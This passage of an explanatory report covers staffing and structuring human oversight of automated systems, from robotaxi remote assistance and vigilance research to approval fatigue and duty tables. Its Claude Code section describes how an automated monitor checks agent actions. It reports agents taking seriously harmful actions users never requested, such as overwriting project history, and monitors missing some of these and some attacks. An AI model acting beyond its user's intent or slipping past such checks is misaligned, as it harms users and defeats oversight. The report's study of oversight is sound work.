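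Lee and colleagues found no sudden drop in performance in their own experiment, in which 28 people from a university set the speeds of simulated aircraft so that none collided. The chance of an error rose steadily with occupancy, from about 28% when people had been busy for a third of the time to about 36% when they had been busy for 90% of it. But the experiment's design makes this result hard to apply to staffing. Each stretch of work began with a short break, after which people worked continuously until their occupancy for that stretch reached 90%. Higher occupancy therefore always came with a longer time since the last break, and nobody worked a whole session at a lower level such as 60%.

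There is also evidence from hospitals, where more is at stake. Rudin and colleagues describe a study that compared staffing levels from four to eight patients per nurse. Eight patients per nurse cost the least and had the highest death rate. In another study of intensive care, survival fell sharply once nurses' workload passed a certain score. Both studies support the general point that overload does harm, although neither measured occupancy or used AI.

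Seventy per cent is a sensible starting point for live work, such as alerts or vehicles, where tasks pile up and delays cause damage. The case for it is weaker for ordinary files, which can wait while the reviewer finishes the previous one. That makes the agency's plan of 80% defensible, but nobody has shown that it is safe. Planning for 70% would take 34 employees instead of 30. The agency could start at 80% and compare how many seeded errors its reviewers catch on busy and quiet days. If they catch clearly fewer on busy days, the agency should pay for the four extra employees.

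### Waymo's 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are the largest public example of a few people supporting many machines. When a robotaxi can't interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can request advice from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

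Dividing the two numbers gives one assistant for every 43 vehicles, but the fleet includes cars that are charging, parked or in for repair. Waymo reports that its fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour when they are moving, which is only a guess, then about 1,600 are on the road at an average moment, or 23 for every assistant. The real figure changes through the day. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

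The 70 assistants do different kinds of work. Some belong to a specialist team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The others answer requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and Waymo sends each request only to an assistant certified to handle it. Fewer than 70 people may therefore be able to answer any particular request.

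When a car needs help, it sends a request to a shared pool of assistants. An available assistant answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Rudin and colleagues contrast this with assigning each person a set of vehicles. Assigning vehicles requires more staff, and the number has to grow with the fleet, but with a shared pool nobody is actively watching a car that hasn't asked for help. The fan-out formula fits assigned vehicles better, and Erlang C fits a shared pool.

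A shared queue this large is efficient on a normal day. Under the Erlang C formula, if 70 people could all answer every request and were busy 80% of the time, only about 5% of requests would have to wait. So 43 vehicles per assistant could be adequate. To judge whether it is, an outsider would need to know how many requests arrive in the busiest hour, how long each takes and how long the cars wait.

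### What Senator Markey learned, and what the companies withheld

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for much of this information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in to help the cars. Waymo withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential business information, and May Mobility withheld its metrics and internal policies on the same ground. Of the seven replies, only Waymo's gives a number of assistants on duty.

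Waymo disclosed that about half of its assistants are in the Philippines, while the other six companies said all of theirs are in the United States. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Every company insisted that its vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. Markey's office doubts this because of a case that federal crash investigators examined, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

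One of Senator Markey's questions, closely related to staffing, was how long a vehicle that requests help waits for a person to begin responding, on average and in the worst case. Most of the answers concerned network delay, the time a signal takes to travel. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. These figures leave out the time a request spends in the queue, which matters much more for staffing because a car might wait minutes when every assistant is busy. Waymo adds that a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, but it gives no worst case, and Markey's report discusses only the network figures.

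Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mislead people, since its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. This is a fair point about how well the cars drive, but a poor reason to withhold waiting times, which would show whether the team is large enough without revealing much about the technology. Waymo already measures its assistants' handling time, and Motional tracks how long it takes to connect and resolve a request. Rudin and colleagues suggest that operations centres measure the response time for stopped vehicles. Large online platforms in Europe must publish their numbers of moderators, which shows that a legal duty can make competitors disclose such figures even when they would rather keep them private.

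### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars could already handle a dark traffic light by treating it as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that their requests came in a "concentrated spike". The assistants fell behind, some cars had to wait, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in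 waves.

Erlang C doesn't cover this situation, because a single event made many cars send requests at the same time. Suppose that 400 cars send requests within a few seconds, and each answer takes half a minute. Seventy assistants would need about three minutes to answer them all. By then the first cars may have reached another dark signal and sent new requests. These numbers are invented, since Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of assistants or the length of the delays. The account does show that the team couldn't cope with this power cut, although Waymo reports that it had coped with smaller ones.

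More assistants might not have been enough, because other things went wrong too. The power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an assistant can't help a car that has no connection. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that somebody may have to free such cars in a particular order. This is difficult when assistants treat each car as a separate request. A shared pool that sends each request to whoever is free has this weakness, unless someone is also assigned to watch the whole street.

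Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account largely supports this. The cars worked as designed, but the company had kept a rule for requesting permission that dated from its early deployment and no longer suited its larger fleet.

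Waymo responded mainly by changing the software. It gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. Its list of immediate steps doesn't include adding assistants. Reducing the number of requests costs less than hiring a larger team, but it also removes human checks. Whether those checks were worth keeping depends on how often the assistants told a car not to go, which Waymo hasn't published.

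The US military found that people who monitored many drones could be overwhelmed in a crisis and bored when things were quiet. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), Missy Cummings, co-author of the corrected fan-out formula, sees robotaxi companies repeating this and other mistakes from the early years of drones. The article cites the power cut as a sign of poor planning for emergencies.

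Regulators have started to respond, but they haven't set staffing numbers. Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets among the new requirements. An emergency plan could easily state how many people will answer if every car in a district stops, but that wouldn't be a legal minimum. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. California has training requirements, which Zoox mentions in its letter, but these don't determine how many trained people should be on duty.

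### Extra staff, a slower system or a safe stop

An organisation that expects peaks in workload can employ enough people to handle them, slow the system when staff are busy, or have the system stop safely until somebody is free. Most organisations will need to combine all three.

Staffing for the peak gives the fastest response and costs the most. If the agency's alerts sometimes double, it needs seven people on the alert desk instead of four to keep waits short. Filling three more seats at all hours would take 20 more employees, who would have little to do most of the time. Borrowing people from other teams would be much cheaper. Rudin and colleagues recommend training floating staff to move between teams, and cite a hospital system that does this with nurses. If the agency moved three of its 25 reviewers to the alert desk for two hours, it would delay only about 48 ordinary applications.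 The reviewers would need to practise handling alerts beforehand, and somebody would need the authority to move them immediately.

Slowing the system works when the organisation controls how fast work arrives. Zoox watches how busy its assistants are, and when they are too busy it can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. The agency could let its AI process fewer applications on days when many reviewers are ill. But slowing down makes customers and applicants wait longer, so managers will be tempted to put it off. A rule agreed in advance, such as holding back new applications whenever more than 300 are waiting, makes the decision easier.

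This helps less in a sudden emergency. Zoox can stop accepting passengers within moments, but the cars already on the road still need help.

A safe stop needs the fewest people, and it often works well for a single machine. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant answers. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose their connection. The problem in San Francisco was that a stop can be safe for one car but dangerous when hundreds of cars stop in the same streets. Axios warned that in an earthquake, flood or fire, stopped robotaxis could block the routes that emergency services need. People also have to restart or collect the stopped vehicles later.

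The agency's equivalent of a safe stop is to hold a suspicious payment until a reviewer has looked at it. That protects the money, but the applicant may need it for rent tomorrow. The agency would have to decide how long it can hold a payment before the delay does more harm than a wrong payment might.

The right mixture depends mostly on what happens to a case while it waits. If waiting does little harm, as with most ordinary applications, the agency can staff for an average day with some room to catch up. If waiting is harmful but the system can pause safely, a moderate team with a firm rule for pausing may be enough. If neither waiting nor pausing is safe, the organisation has to staff for the peak or run a smaller system. For a robotaxi company, that means limiting the number of cars in a city to what its assistants and recovery crews can handle in an emergency.

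A calculation can't show that such a limit is right, because too much depends on how the machines and people behave together. After the power cut, Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported Koopman's view that regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that companies can handle an earthquake. A drill could supply some of that proof. The company would send its assistants several hundred simulated requests at once, cut off part of the network, and measure how long the last car waits.

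## Long sessions, heavy volumes and the choice of cases to review

The staffing calculation for the invented agency assumes that a reviewer given six minutes per case will check the fortieth case of the day as well as the first. This assumption can fail in two ways. People who watch for occasional signals tend to detect fewer of them as a session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even at the start of a session.

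### The vigilance decrement

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research since Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, in which observers watched a clock hand that occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. They detected fewer jumps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to pay attention made no difference.

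The size of the decline varies. Klein and Feltmate redraw results from three early laboratories where about 30 signals appeared each hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% by the end of the sessions in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. People's ability to tell signals from non-signals fell by an average of 0.73 standard deviations between the start and end of a session. A few very large effects raised this average, and the median decline was 0.55.

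Researchers disagree about whether people become worse at telling signals apart over a long session or only more reluctant to report them. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many modern experiments mistake reluctance for lost ability, because participants raise so few false alarms that the two are hard to separate. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but think it goes too far to dismiss lost ability. The answer affects what a manager should do. A reviewer who can no longer see that a payslip contradicts the recommendation needs a rest, while one who half-notices the contradiction and lets it pass may need an easier way to reject the recommendation.

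Most of this research used signals that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical scans instead stay on the screen until the expert moves on, and so do the agency's applications. The agency's alert desk is closer to Mackworth's clock, because somebody has to act on an alert before the money goes out.

### Why people miss rare errors

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to missing more targets when targets are rare.

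*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where about half the images contained a target with searches where targets were much rarer, usually in 2% to 5% of images. When targets were rare, people were far more inclined to say nothing was there, an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Across many tasks, people miss about 10% of targets when targets are common and 30% or 40% when they are rare. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations, because small studies reported the largest effects and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

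Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, but Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right. When almost every message confirms that there was nothing to find, people learn to expect nothing. An agency that told its reviewers "correct" after each accepted recommendation might likewise teach them to expect no errors.

The agency's AI gets 60 of 1,200 recommendations wrong, or 5%, and its reviewers miss about 4 of them. Suppose a better version gets only 12 wrong. If reviewers grew used to correct recommendations and caught 60% of errors instead of 94%, they would miss about 5 a day, so applicants would gain nothing from the improvement. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that the effect is as strong for office files as for image searches. But a manager who sees the AI improve shouldn't assume that reviewers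 still catch the same share of its errors.

There is little reason to expect breaks to help reviewers catch rare errors, because the errors are just as rare after a break. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback increased detection of rare targets, and they also produced more false alarms.

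### Session limits in airports and clinics

EU rules allow airport security officers to inspect X-ray images of baggage for 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a ten-minute break or rotate to a different task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, found no research on X-ray screening behind this limit. An airport security expert told them the limit probably came from laboratory work on vigilance.

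A four-month study at an international airport tested longer bag-screening sessions. Twenty-two officers could screen for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The airport's software adds pictures of weapons and other banned items to the images of some real bags, partly so that officers see threats more often, and records whether they notice. Among the officers with longer sessions, detection stayed stable over time when bags arrived at a low or average rate, but fell when the rate was high.

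An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. When officers handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they detected 94% of the added threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share they missed roughly doubled in half an hour.

Buser and colleagues think regulators should consider limiting sessions to 30 or 40 minutes. Their evidence for a full hour is weaker, because the average session lasted 35 minutes and officers could stop when they felt tired. The longest sessions may have been the ones in which officers still felt alert.

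The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no vigilance decrement. It analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers the experts found didn't change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also became quicker, going from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

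These experts set their own pace and chose when to rest, which may explain why the result differed from laboratory findings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues don't assume it holds for other work, but they want screening programmes to leave these choices to the experts rather than limit viewing time. English guidance for cervical screening, by contrast, prescribes a break every 10 to 15 minutes. A Norwegian study of mammograms found that cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases.

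There isn't much evidence that compulsory breaks improve accuracy in realistic checking work. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had security officers screen simulated baggage for an hour and found no decline in performance, with or without breaks, although those who worked straight through reported more distress. In *Face matching in a long task*, neither enforced rest nor switching desks kept people accurate at comparing faces. According to *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, research on how long controllers should work without a break is often contradictory.

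The agency could therefore let its ordinary reviewers choose their own breaks, as long as their targets leave time for breaks. A fixed limit on session length makes more sense at the alert desk, because staff there can't control when alerts arrive. A limit of 30 minutes in busy periods would be a cautious starting point, after which staff could swap places with colleagues reviewing applications. Swapping costs the agency much less than giving staff a rest, because they keep working.

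### One dangerous command among routine prompts

AI agents have brought this problem to people who never expected to do monitoring work. By default, Claude Code has traditionally asked users before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company reported that users approve 97% of these prompts.

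A high approval rate may only mean that most commands are safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment to find out whether people would notice a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that never actually ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

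The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. People who saw only a few prompts might have read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

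Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The testers' decline could reflect tiredness, boredom or a growing expectation that every prompt was safe. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when the command would appear. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions alone would still have let most of them through.

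There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% applies elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Each was given only one planted command, so the test can't show whether people become more careful after being caught out. Above all, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it benefits when customers let its agent work without interruption. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

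Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. An AI model also graded the harm.

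### How the automatic approval mode works

In Anthropic's auto mode, file reads and searches go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. An AI model checks most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services.

The model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's early tests, this first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass, which reviews the blocked actions, cut that rate to 0.4%. The model is given the user's request and the agent's planned action, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

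But in the same tests, the check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. In later tests with hostile examples from the safety company Apollo Research, improvements to the check reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

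Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all prompts, but it may be worse for someone who reads every command carefully. In August, the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

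### Amazon's case against routine approval

The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports an argument by Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, that companies rely too much on people approving an agent's actions. Brandwine compares these reviewers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He says reviewers also start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

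Amazon's alternative is to limit what an agent can do and make the person who deployed it responsible for the result. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and further limits depend on the task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the logs record its actions separately from the employee's. Holding someone responsible afterwards can't restore a deleted database, so prevention depends mostly on the access limits, which Brandwine doesn't present as foolproof.

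Amazon still uses human review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a failure in which it lost orders. This is compatible with Brandwine's argument, because an expert examining a whole change is doing different work from someone clicking through hundreds of prompts.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, share much of this diagnosis but want companies to redesign oversight around people's limits. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents all day do less of the underlying work themselves and so lose the skill and awareness of context they need to spot a mistake. Passi also co-wrote the report on agents in the biology laboratory.

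They also warn of a feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which are then even harder to check properly.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Another objection is that better explanations from the AI will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people rarely read explanations in depth, and that no screen design can remove the fatigue of a long session.

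The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also recommend limiting what agents may do without approval, which is close to Amazon's position. Research on automation supports many of these measures separately, but Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them together. The claim that overseeing agents erodes people's skills rests partly on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI.

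### Fewer and larger decisions

An organisation can also ask people to make fewer but more substantial decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms of the user's goal, while a prompt may show a single technical command, with dozens more to come.

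People clearly engage more with plans than with single commands, but the contrast doesn't prove that they check plans better. Users may reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different approach, and most single commands are probably harmless. Anthropic could test whether users also catch more errors in plans by planting a dangerous step in some of them and counting how many users notice it.

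Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. The steps of one task are connected, so a reviewer who sees them together can notice that the fourth doesn't follow from the third. By contrast, when Cigna's doctors signed 50 refusals at once, the claims were unrelated, and seeing them together didn't help a doctor understand any single patient's case. An action that the agent can't undo still needs approval before it happens.

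The agency's cases are already whole decisions, so it has less to gain. If it replaced its AI with an agent that asked permission for every register search and every letter to an employer, it could let the searches go ahead without approval and ask reviewers to approve the letters and the final award.

### Screening, and the errors it hides

Automated screening can direct people's time to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the agency buys a second program that looks for signs of error in the AI's recommendations. It sends 300 of the day's 1,200 cases to reviewers and releases the other 900. Of the 60 wrong recommendations, 50 are among the 300 and 10 are among the 900. (Under the UK rules described earlier, those 900 would count as solely automated decisions, with the duties that follow.)

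| Arrangement | Hours of review per day | Wrong recommendations missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,200 at 3 minutes | 60 | 26 |
| Review all 1,200 at 4.5 minutes | 90 | 13 |
| Review all 1,200 at 6 minutes | 120 | 4 |
| Screen, then review 300 at 6 minutes | 30 | 13 |

In this invented example, screening misses as many errors as reviewing every case for 4.5 minutes, but takes a third of the hours. It misses three times as many as reviewing every case for six minutes. An agency with enough time to spend six minutes on every case would therefore miss more errors if it switched to screening, while one whose reviewers have only three minutes per case would miss fewer. The saving in hours is probably overstated, since the cases the program selects are likely to be harder and to take more than six minutes.

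Screening also makes errors more common in the cases that the remaining reviewers see. They would encounter an error in one case out of six instead of one in 20, and the research on rare targets suggests that they would miss a smaller share of the errors.

The drawback is that nobody looks at the 900. The number of errors reviewers find among the 300 doesn't show how many there are among the 900. Suppose a large employer changes the layout of its payslips, and the AI starts misreading 40 more applications a day. If the screening program doesn't recognise this kind of mistake, it releases all 40. The reviewers' 300 cases look the same as before, and the agency learns of the problem only when applicants complain.

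To find such errors, the agency has to fully review a random sample of the released cases. If it checked 60 of the 900 each day, and reviewers caught 94% of the errors they saw, it would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the misread payslips on the first day. If the screening program instead picked the 60 cases it rated most doubtful, the sample would tend to leave out the kinds of errors the program fails to detect.

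The agency should also mix the 60 cases into the reviewers' ordinary queue without marking them. Reviewers who knew that a program had already cleared a case would have reason to expect no error in it.

### How many cases to sample

The size of the sample depends on how common the errors are and how many of them reviewers catch. Let e be the share of cases that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and n the number of cases in the sample. Then:

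Chance of catching at least one error = 1 − (1 − e × c)ⁿ

If 1% of cases are wrong and reviewers miss nothing, each case has a 99% chance of producing no finding. The chance that 299 cases all produce none is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%, so a sample of 299 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one error. If reviewers miss half the errors, each case has a 99.5% chance of producing no finding, and the agency needs to sample 598 cases for the same 95% chance.

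| Share of cases that are wrong | Sample needed if reviewers miss nothing | Sample needed if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Reviewing 60 cases a day takes six hours. At that rate, the agency would need a five-day week to review 299 cases and two weeks to review 598. Sampling is a slow way to find very rare mistakes. Errors that affect one case in a thousand would take about ten weeks to find, even if reviewers caught every error in the cases they checked.

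If reviewers check 299 cases and find no errors, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, provided its reviewers would have noticed any errors. If they miss half the errors, the same result rules out only rates above about 2%. Catching one error doesn't establish how common such errors are. If reviewers found six in 299 cases, the best estimate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%.

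A random sample of the whole caseload can also miss problems in a small group of cases. If 12 of the 900 cases released each day involve foreign documents, a random sample of 60 will include fewer than one of them on average. The agency could review all 12 for an extra 72 minutes a day and keep their results separate when it estimates the overall error rate.

Checking one in 15 of the cases the program releases catches at most about one error in 15 before it does harm, so sampling protects few of those applicants. Its main benefit is that the agency learns when to fix the AI or the screening program. If a single mistake could be disastrous, such as a refusal that could make someone lose their home, the agency should send the case to a reviewer whatever the program predicts.

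## Assigning duties, authority and escalation

If the agency's daily sample shows the AI has started misreading payslips, somebody has to decide whether to stop using its recommendations. The reviewers may assume their shift lead is dealing with it, while the shift lead assumes the engineers already know. Role clarity means that each person knows their duties, their authority and where their responsibility ends. An organisation can create it by writing this down before anything goes wrong.

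Role conflict occurs when one person has duties that interfere with each other. QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a research summary from an American centre that studies the child welfare workforce, describes role ambiguity (the opposite of role clarity) as a lack of information and role conflict as too much contradictory information. A better job description can resolve ambiguity but not conflict, because a reviewer may understand that they must check every document and finish 60 cases a day, and still be unable to do both.

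### Role ambiguity and job performance

People who are unsure what their job requires tend to perform somewhat worse. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples covering 35,265 employees. The table gives its correlations between stressors and performance, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means performance always falls exactly in step as the stressor increases.

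| Measure of performance | Role ambiguity | Role conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All measures combined | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Employees' ratings of themselves | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Supervisors' ratings | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Objective measures, such as sales | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Quantity of work | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Quality of work | −0.22 | −0.16 |

A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If clarity and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with clearer-than-average roles would perform better than average, compared with 42% of the rest. For role conflict, the figures would be 53% of people with less conflict than average and 47% of people with more.

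Even these figures may exaggerate the effect. Gilboa and colleagues adjusted them upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires, and before that the combined figure for ambiguity was −0.20. The relationship is stronger where employees rated their own performance than where supervisors rated it, perhaps because people who feel lost at work also tend to rate themselves low. An earlier review, *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance* (Abramis, 1994), found only a very weak link between ambiguity and performance. The strength of the link also varies widely between workplaces. Gilboa and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for ambiguity mostly lies between −0.44 and −0.04, so in some jobs ambiguity is barely related to performance.

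Unclear duties may make people perform badly, but people who are struggling may also feel less sure of what their managers want. In *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (1985), Jackson and Schuler warned that most studies measured everything at one moment, so they couldn't clearly show which caused the other.

A newer analysis of 515 studies from six decades, led by Gargi Sawhney of Auburn University, again finds ambiguity more damaging than conflict or overload. According to HRD's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*, ambiguity accounts for 80.7% of the decline in task performance. That figure is probably ambiguity's share of what the three problems explain together. It can't mean that unclear duties cut performance by four-fifths, which would be far out of line with the earlier correlations. People Matters' *Journal of vocational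 behaviour report* adds that role conflict had the strongest link with burnout and with wanting to leave. That should concern any agency that has just spent weeks training reviewers it could lose.

This research does not show that clear duties matter more than time. Gilboa and colleagues found almost no link between feeling overloaded and overall performance (−0.08), but they did find one with quality of work (−0.16), and quality is the point of oversight work. They also note that good workers may take on more tasks, which would hide some of the harm from overload.

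None of these analyses looked specifically at people who oversee AI. The best argument for writing duties down is that it takes so little time. Sawhney suggests regular conversations between managers and staff, perhaps five minutes a month. For the agency's 30 reviewers, that would take a total of two and a half hours a month of managers' time and the same of reviewers' time.

### Writing the duty table

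Gaube and colleagues supply a template for documenting oversight. For each overseer it asks about authority, such as whether they can halt the system, and about responsibilities, including decision thresholds and escalation procedures. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise, under a stated rule and deadline. The template has no field for deputies or for changes of shift, so an organisation has to add those itself. The whole procedure could run as follows:

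1. List every monitoring and intervention duty as an action that a colleague could watch someone do. "Compare the income figure with the payslips" passes this test, while "ensure accuracy" doesn't.
2. Give each duty one owner on each shift, and a deputy who takes over at a stated point, such as when the owner is absent or hasn't answered for 15 minutes.
3. State what the owner may stop without asking anyone.
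4. Set the threshold at which the owner must escalate, the person who receives the problem, and the deadline.
5. Write down what the outgoing shift must tell the incoming one.

For the invented agency, the result might look like this:

| Role | Watches | May stop without permission | Must escalate | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Each recommendation, against the original documents | The decision on that case | The same mistake twice in a day: to the shift lead, within 30 minutes | A reviewer the shift lead names |
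| Shift lead | Total rejections and the length of the queue, every hour | All decisions on one type of case | 105 rejections in a day, or any pause: to the engineer and compliance officer, within an hour | The most senior reviewer on duty |
| System engineer | Results of the daily sample, errors by document type, changes to the AI | The AI's recommendations for any type of case | A fault still present after one working day: to the compliance officer, the same day | A second engineer on call |
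| Compliance officer | Complaints, lost appeals, legal advice | All use of the AI | Any doubt about legality: to the head of the agency, within one working day | A lawyer outside the operations department |

The threshold of 105 comes from the agency's earlier figures. On a normal day, reviewers correctly reject 56 recommendations and wrongly reject about 23, or roughly 80 in all. Chance alone would push the total to 90 or more on about one day in seven, so a threshold of 90 would produce a false alarm most weeks, and the engineer would soon stop taking it seriously. Chance would push the total to 105 or more on fewer than one day in a hundred. If the AI began misreading 40 extra payslips a day, rejections would rise to about 118, and the total would pass 105 on more than nine days in ten. (The threshold has to rise in proportion on a day with more cases.)

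Individual reviewers would be much slower to notice the fault. Forty misread payslips spread over 25 people come to one or two each, so many reviewers would see nothing unusual. The agency therefore needs someone to count rejections across the whole shift, even if every reviewer reports conscientiously. If a rejection takes seven and a half minutes longer to record than an acceptance, the extra rejections also use up nearly five hours of reviewers' time a day, about as much as one reviewer spends on casework.

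The power to pause the system is useful only if shift leads are willing to use it. The agency should expect a few false alarms and not punish them, because an unnecessary pause delays some applicants by a day or so, while a wrong refusal may take months to correct. If every pause in a year was justified, the shift leads were probably waiting too long. The agency should also test each pause function in the software, since a button that doesn't work would be one of the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

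Problems easily get lost between shifts. The outgoing shift lead should hand over a written list of what is on hold, why, and which escalations nobody has answered. The outgoing lead remains responsible for everything on the list until the incoming lead signs for it. The agency also needs a rule that a pause stays in force if the engineer doesn't reply within the deadline, so that nobody can end a pause by ignoring it.

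### Two overseers who rely on each other

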